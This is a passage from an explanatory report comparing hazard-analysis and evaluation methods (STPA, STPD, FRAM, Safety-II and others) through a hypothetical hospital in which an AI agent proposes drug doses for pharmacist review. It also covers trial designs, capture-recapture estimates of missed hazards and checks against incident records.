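Evidence from before launch covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, sees a similar weakness in STPA, because the analyst identifies hazardous scenarios and constraints largely at the design stage. A system's possible states also multiply quickly, and 20 yes-or-no variables already produce more than a million (2²⁰). Harel's extension, system-theoretic process design (STPD), therefore adds checks that run while the system operates.

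The designer starts with what the system must do for the people and organisations outside it, then defines a limited number of scenarios. In STPD, a scenario is a type of situation with its own rules, such as "routine dosing", rather than an account of causes, as it is in STPA. For each scenario, the designer specifies which actions are permitted, which mode each component must be in and which other scenarios the system may switch to. The designer then uses STPA to examine the control actions within this structure, and finally plans alarms, troubleshooting and recovery.

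During operation, a shared record, which Harel calls the canonical scenario representation, identifies the active scenario. Software compares each component's mode with the record and blocks commands that do not fit. When the scenario changes, the system switches to a safe mode until every component has confirmed the change. It also enters a safe mode when it cannot confidently match the situation to any scenario.

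Harel illustrates the idea with past accidents. In a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001, replacing the battery in a GPS unit reset it to navigation mode, so it gave its own position instead of a Taliban target's. The unit worked as designed, but its mode no longer suited what the soldiers were doing. With STPD, the active scenario would have been something like "mark a target", and the software would have rejected a unit in navigation mode. Harel similarly interprets the Therac-25 overdoses as a mismatch between the software, the hardware and the operator's intention during a rapid change of state.

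Nobody has yet tried STPD on a working system, and it is easy to name the right scenario after an accident. Harel writes that the theory needs formal definitions and empirical validation. He also acknowledges that it depends heavily on well-chosen scenarios, that keeping components synchronised takes time, and that it does not solve the problems of software bugs, faulty sensors or cyberattacks.

The criticism of STPA is partly unfair. STPA analysts don't have to list every state, and they also write constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. But STPA does not supply software to detect false assumptions during operation, so Harel is right that somebody has to design it.

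A consistency check can miss an error that every part of the system shares. On the hospital's busy day, the agent, the pharmacist and the nurse are all doing routine dosing. Their modes match, so the software finds nothing wrong, even though the agent is using the previous day's blood result. The check would catch this only if the designer had included a same-day result in the definition of routine dosing, and a designer who had thought of that could have written R-1 without STPD.

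The safe mode also requires foresight. A long hold on all 100 doses would leave patients without a drug they need, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait.

The shared record could still help with the dose that nobody released. It could list "waiting for results" as a scenario that the agent, the pharmacist and the nurse can see, and name the person responsible for ending it. The hospital would then have a practical way to enforce R-3.

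## How can a new framework be compared with the established methods?

People who propose a new framework rarely test it against an older one. Barrett and colleagues, for instance, state that they did not compare their STPA-based table with frameworks built on other methods. Readers often have only lists of features to compare, and the framework with the most features looks best.

Such lists mislead because the approaches serve different purposes. An accident model such as STAMP is a general account of what causes accidents, while a hazard analysis such as STPA is a method for listing the dangers in one system. Design guidance, such as the joint activity heuristics, gives designers rules to follow, and a metric gives evaluators a number.

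The metrics in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) illustrate the difference. A person judges a case alone, sees an AI recommendation that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and then gives a final judgement. Suppose the hospital tries this with 50 patients for whom the agent proposes the wrong dose. The pharmacist chooses the right dose for 40 of them when working alone but for only 28 after seeing the agent's proposal, so the pharmacist's accuracy on these patients falls from 80% to 56%.

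An analyst using STPA would list "the pharmacist approves a wrong dose" without such a figure. But to prepare 50 realistic wrong proposals, the evaluator had to know how the agent goes wrong, which a hazard analysis is meant to identify. The evaluator also has to measure the benefit of correct proposals, because a pharmacist who ignored the agent altogether would do no worse on these 50 patients but would get no help from it with any others.

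### What each approach is for

The table compares four established approaches with the five newer proposals. The unit of analysis is what the analyst examines one at a time. Most sources don't state an assumption about the agent's intent, so that column is partly inferred from how each approach works.

| Approach | Purpose | Unit of analysis | Human action | Agent's intent | Data needed | Output |
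|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Explain accidents | Control of the whole system | A decision that follows from a process model | No assumption | None until an analyst applies it | Concepts on which to build methods |
| STPA | Find hazards in advance | A command in its context | A command that may be unsafe | No assumption; the analyst can suppose the worst | The design, and who controls what | Unsafe control actions, scenarios, requirements |
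| Safety-II | Learn from everyday work | Ordinary work | An adjustment that usually succeeds | People mean to do good work | Observation and talks with staff | Priorities for managers |
| FRAM | Trace how variations combine | A function | An activity whose output varies | Everyone is trying to do the job | Observation and interviews | A model, and variations to monitor or damp |
| Joint activity design and testing | Improve and test a machine's display | A person working with the machine | A judgement that the machine can improve or spoil | Helpful, but sometimes wrong | A display and test cases | Ratings and joint performance |
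| Joint human-AI reliability | Measure a safety check | One hazard that both may miss | A chance of missing the hazard | Makes errors but does not deceive | Known hazards, tried on both | The share that both miss |
| Resilience metrics for embodied agents | Measure tolerance of disturbance | An agent's run at a task | Mostly absent | Pursues the task | Runs under increasing disturbance | Stress capacity and recovery cost |
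| Taxonomy for validating agentic systems | Organise evidence | A type of concern | One of several things to test | No single assumption | Research and test records | A map of missing evidence |
| System-theoretic process design (STPD) | Design checks for use during operation | An operating scenario | An action that the scenario permits or forbids | No assumption; software blocks forbidden commands | A list of scenarios and modes | Permitted states, alarms, recovery plans |

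Only STPA, FRAM and STPD can be compared directly, because each leads to findings about dangers in a particular system. STPD does so in part because it includes STPA. STAMP and Safety-II have no hit rate of their own, because they produce findings only through the people and methods that apply them.

The data each approach needs also affect any comparison. An analyst can begin STPA from design documents before a system exists, while FRAM needs people who already do the work. A trial based on documents would therefore favour STPA, and one that gave analysts two weeks on a hospital ward would probably help FRAM more.

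### Three methods and one robot

In *Teaming with industrial cobots* (2021), Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues applied STAMP, FRAM and EAST to a collaborative robot, which works beside people without a fence between them. EAST is the basis of EAST-BL, the broken-links method that Hulme and colleagues tested. With EAST, the analyst draws networks of tasks, information and the people or machines involved, then calculates which points are most central.

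The robot has an arm for heavy tools, mounted on a mobile platform. The platform drives itself between jobs and stays locked while the operator uses the arm to move an object. When the operator drills a row of holes in a concrete structure, the platform follows them sideways from one hole to the next. The operator drills with their back to the robot and the arm reaching over their head, so the platform could injure them if it moved towards the structure.

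The platform's mode changes stood out in all three analyses. When the operator grips the arm's two handles, the robot also receives a signal that affects what the platform does next, and the operator may not realise this. The STAMP control structure shows the signal reaching several subsystems. In the 23-function FRAM model, guiding the arm by hand belongs to two groups of functions. Mode management ranked first on four of the six measures that Adriaensen and colleagues calculated from the EAST network. They recommend that the robot clearly indicate its mode and that operators learn how their actions change it.

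The same team analysed the same scenario and facts with all three methods. Using one team avoids differences in skill, but anything the researchers learned from the first analysis could influence the next two. They also invented the conditions for switching modes, using a press release and a video of a real robot. A case built around three modes is likely to make mode changes look important in any diagram. The agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that each would reveal the problem in a factory.

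Adriaensen and colleagues left STPA to a separate paper, so their comparison used STAMP without the steps that turn a control structure into a list of unsafe control actions. They had no accident records and no operators or designers to consult, and they did not count the hazards each method found. They describe the case as a demonstration and acknowledge most of these limits.

Their advice on when to use each method is more useful. They consider a control structure well suited to early design, when engineers are still deciding what controls what, and FRAM and EAST better suited to a running system, once unplanned relationships have appeared. STPA also leads the analyst to constraints, while FRAM and EAST leave the choice of remedy more open.

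### Two analysts and one water supply

In *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* by Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2025), one member of the team, from the German Aerospace Center, used FRAM and another used STPA. They exchanged results only after each had finished a model.

Both started from the same published mathematical model of a shared resource, such as water. In the model, users harvest the resource and pay fees to the organisations that maintain the canals or roads they need. If maintenance is poor, harvests shrink, and users may leave and stop paying.

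The STPA analyst identified three control loops and three ways they could fail: fees or payoffs that make users leave, too little maintenance, and overharvesting. The FRAM analyst needed a sequence of activities. The published model did not contain one, so the analyst chose one process, the use of a resource, and considered what would happen if each of seven functions increased or decreased. For example, more political will could speed up access to the resource, while less could delay or end the project.

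Demmer and colleagues concluded that STPA and FRAM led to similar views of the main problems and that neither is better in general. They suggested using STPA first, for hazards that an organisation can foresee and prevent, and then FRAM, to study how it copes with the rest.

Demmer and colleagues were particularly interested in delays, which also cause the trouble in the hospital. Neither diagram shows a delay by itself, but the FRAM analyst has to think about timing to decide whether the next function waits for a late output or goes ahead without it. In the STPA step for unsafe control actions, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst check whether each command could be missing or delayed. Demmer and colleagues say this step does not explicitly cover either problem, so their comparison understates how well STPA handles delays.

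In Demmer and colleagues' comparison, the analysts worked separately from a shared model, so neither analysis influenced the other. But each method had only one analyst, so we can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the method or the person. The FRAM analyst also stopped before working out how variations combine, and because the model was a set of equations, there was no everyday work to observe. The comparison did not count hazards or check the results against a real water supply, and Demmer and colleagues consider both methods difficult to validate.

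They found only a few earlier comparisons. In one, McCormack and colleagues had different analysts apply STPA, FRAM and two other methods, then checked the results against a benchmark analysis. This is closer to a test, although the task was again hypothetical.

### A fairer test

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts et al., 2014) reports a better-controlled comparison of two other methods. Two groups analysed a London service in which pharmacists adjust patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks.

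One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a form of structured brainstorming built on "what if" questions, and found 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had a full or partial match on the other. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group gave its highest rating and marked for further analysis had a full match on the SWIFT list.

But the FMEA workshop lasted six hours, including lunch, and the SWIFT workshop lasted two. The FMEA group's longer list might have come from the extra time, since the SWIFT group found about 30 risks an hour and the FMEA group about 13. The groups were also made up of different people, which could explain some of the difference.

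The hospital could improve on this design to compare STPA with a new framework:

1. Prepare one case and one information pack, including the timetable, a month of laboratory records and notes from observing the staff.
2. Recruit at least three teams per method, match their professions, and train each team only in its own method. Add three teams that use no named method.
3. Give every team the same number of hours.
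4. Rewrite the findings in a common form, pool them, and have independent judges assess them without knowing which team wrote what.
5. Seal the teams' lists, and compare them with the incidents that occur over the next two years.

The organisers would also need someone who knows the hospital to answer teams' questions. This person should answer only what a team asks, because a good method prompts people to ask for facts that nobody thought to put in the pack. The common form is meant to hide which method a team used, since a judge who reads "unsafe control action" will recognise the method at once.

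Having three teams per method helps separate the effects of the method from those of the people using it. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards even from the same sources. With three teams per method, the organisers can compare three pairs within each method and nine pairs across methods. If two STPA teams agree with each other no more than either agrees with a team using the new framework, most of the difference in results probably comes from the teams. The teams without a named method would show what experienced staff can find by meeting for the same length of time.

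The organisers need several measures, because a team could do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What to count | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of real hazards in the pool that a team found | The pool omits anything that every team missed |
| Unique findings | Real hazards that only one method's teams found | A trivial hazard counts as much as a deadly one |
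| False alarms | Findings that the judges reject | Judges may reject a real danger that they have never met |
| Agreement | The overlap between teams using the same method | Teams may agree because they share a mistake |
| Cost | Hours of work, including training | Experienced facilitators may be scarce |
| Usable requirements | Requirements that designers could build and test | Easy changes may crowd out important ones |

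R-1 is a usable requirement because a programmer can implement it and a tester can check it, unlike "Pharmacists should take care with old results." Nine teams of four working 12 hours would need 432 person-hours, excluding training, so several hospitals might have to share the expense.

Judges also need a rule for deciding when two findings are the same. In the warfarin study, two researchers matched the lists independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then added a category for partial matches, such as when one group listed staff being unaware of a patient's transport needs and the other listed a failure to identify special requirements of any kind.

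This procedure suits methods that produce a list of hazards. To test design guidance, the hospital could ask some designers to use it and others not to, then compare how well pharmacists work with the resulting screens. A metric needs a different test, such as checking whether agents with a higher stress capacity in a simulation cause fewer problems in use.

### How many hazards did both teams miss?

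Suppose an STPA team finds 14 real hazards in the hospital and a team using a new framework finds 11. Seven appear on both lists, so together the teams found 14 + 11 − 7 = 18. The new framework added four hazards to those found with STPA. If the hospital had used the new framework first, STPA would have added seven.

To calculate coverage properly, the hospital would need to know how many hazards exist, including those that both teams missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and they use the capture-recapture method to estimate the total. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

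In the hospital, the STPA team had already found 7 of the 11 hazards on the other list, or about 64%. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is

14 × 11 / 7 = 22

The estimate implies that four hazards remain on neither list.

Researchers introduced capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two inspectors look for faults in a document independently, and the overlap between the faults they find helps the team decide whether to inspect it again. This decision matters because inspections found only 57% of defects on average in a literature review cited by El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*.

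The formula assumes that one inspector's chance of finding a defect does not depend on whether the other found it, and that all defects are equally easy to find, but some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose the hospital really has 30 hazards, 10 obvious and 20 subtle, and the teams find the following shares of each kind.

| | Obvious (10) | Subtle (20) | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
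| STPA team | 80% | 30% | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| New framework team | 74% | 18% | 7.4 + 3.6 = 11 |
| Both teams | 59.2% | 5.4% | 5.9 + 1.1 = 7 |

Even though the teams work independently, the formula gives 22 hazards instead of 30. Most of the hazards that both teams find are obvious ones, so the overlap makes both teams look more thorough than they are. Shared blind spots are a more extreme case of the same problem. If neither team knows when laboratory results arrive, neither can find the hazards that depend on those times. The estimate would stay at 22 however many of these hazards there were, because they change none of the three numbers in the formula.

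This probably happened in the warfarin study. Potts and colleagues estimated that 190 risks might exist, of which the two workshops had found about 110. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a main source of danger, but it was largely missing from both lists. Both groups used a diagram that covered only the parts of the service that the service itself controlled.

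Their estimate also depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. They counted each as half a match, but the same formula would give about 150 risks if every partial match counted fully and about 258 if none counted. The hospital's lists were shorter, so a single decision about whether two items match can change the result noticeably. Six matches instead of seven would raise the estimate from 22 to nearly 26, and eight would lower it to about 19.

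Both studies of two analysts favor Chapman's formula, which corrects for small samples. It adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives (15 × 12 / 8) − 1 = 21.5 for the hospital. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six versions of capture-recapture in simulations with 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. Chapman's formula led to the best decisions about whether to repeat an inspection, and those decisions were better than never repeating one.

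*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found, however, that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the number of defects. These results are compatible, because an estimate can be too low and still be high enough to justify another inspection. The hospital should treat the estimate of 22 as a reason to search for at least four more hazards, and should keep searching after finding four.

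The estimate can also be too high. If a new framework directs people towards hazards that STPA users tend to overlook, and away from those they find easily, the two lists will overlap less than independent lists would. The small overlap inflates the estimated total, even though the two methods together may have found most of the hazards. This is a real possibility when the framework was designed to fill gaps in STPA.

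### Waiting for incidents

Comparing the analyses with incidents later on provides evidence that does not depend on what the teams or judges thought of. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, made a similar comparison for two English hospital teams that had used FMEA to study the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports from the previous three years. The teams had foreseen the types of incident in 13 of them.

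Of the other nine, seven concerned doses that patients had not received, which is a surprising gap in a study of drug treatment. STPA might have closed this gap, because in its third step the analyst first considers, for each command, what happens if the controller does not give it. A trial of STPA on the same drugs could test this.

In radiotherapy, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that one centre's FMEA had not anticipated 13 of 38 incidents. It therefore anticipated 66% of incidents, compared with 59% for the antibiotic analysis. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few incidents. For the 22 antibiotic reports, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to almost 80%.

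The antibiotic incidents happened before the analyses, so team members could have remembered some of them. The hospital trial would avoid this by sealing the lists and comparing them with later incidents. The hospital could also review reports during the trial instead of waiting until the end. In a radiotherapy pilot described in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a safety officer checked reports of new problems as they came in to see whether the problems were already in the database of failure modes.

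Recorded incidents are also an imperfect standard. Staff don't report everything, and two years without a reported incident don't prove that a hazard was a false alarm. A successful analysis can also prevent the incidents that would have confirmed it. If the STPA team foresees overdoses from old blood results and the hospital introduces R-1, those overdoses may never happen, and the incident database will then have no record of them to compare with the team's prediction.

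The hospital can partly solve this by recording the changes it makes and counting near misses. Each time the agent holds a dose because of R-1 and the late result then shows that the patient's kidney function has declined, the hospital has evidence that R-1 probably prevented an overdose.

### Four problems in the hospital

The hospital case contains four problems for comparing the approaches: the old blood result, the hurried review, the unclear authority over held doses, and errors that the agent and pharmacist are likely to make together. Because the case is invented and its problems are known, the comparison can only indicate what an analyst could find with each approach, and it cannot replace the trial. STAMP has no separate row because the analyst applies it through STPA.

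| Approach | Old blood result | Hurried review | Unclear authority | Correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Yes, with the timetable | Partly, as a cause of wrong approvals | Yes, with STPA-Teaming | Shared cause, but no rate |
| Safety-II | If someone studies a busy day | Yes | If staff discuss held doses | Not directly |
| FRAM | Yes, if the model includes the result's age | Yes | Partly | Shared cause, but no rate |
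| Joint activity design and testing | Missing date on the screen | Yes, in a timed test | Partly | Yes, if the test includes old results |
| Joint human-AI reliability | Only if it is among the test cases | Only if the test is timed | No | Yes, as a rate |
| Resilience metrics for embodied agents | If the tester varies the delay | If the tester adapts them to the pharmacist | No | No |
| Taxonomy for validating agentic systems | No, only missing evidence | No, only missing evidence | No, only missing evidence | No, only missing evidence |
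| STPD | If the designer requires a same-day result | Not directly | Yes, if each scenario has a named owner | Not if every part shares the error |

Analysts can find the old blood result with either STPA or FRAM, but only if they know when laboratory results arrive. If the information pack omitted these times and nobody asked for them, both teams could miss the problem, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

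In the hurried review, an STPA analyst can learn from the timetable that the pharmacist has 72 seconds per proposal, but not that the pharmacist habitually approves usual doses in 30 seconds. Neither figure shows how many wrong doses get through, so the hospital would also need the timed test.

An analyst using FRAM can miss the authority gap, because FRAM doesn't require the analyst to name who carries out each function. If "give drug" has the precondition "dose released", the analyst can complete the model by adding a function called "release dose" without saying who releases it. In the hospital, it is unclear who does. STPA-Teaming is the better choice here.

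Correlated error is the clearest reason the hospital needs more than one kind of approach. An analyst can use STPA or FRAM to see that the agent and the pharmacist rely on the same outdated result, but needs a test to learn how often both are wrong. The measured rate depends on which cases the tester includes.

Suppose the pharmacist catches 90% of wrong proposals with a visible mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, but only 20% of those based on an old result. In a test with 36 visible mistakes and 4 old results, the pharmacist would catch about 33 of 40, or 83%. If the wrong proposals on the wards are 10 visible mistakes and 30 old results, the pharmacist would catch only 15 of 40, or 38%. A tester who had not seen the hazard analysis could easily choose the first set of cases and conclude that the check was working well.
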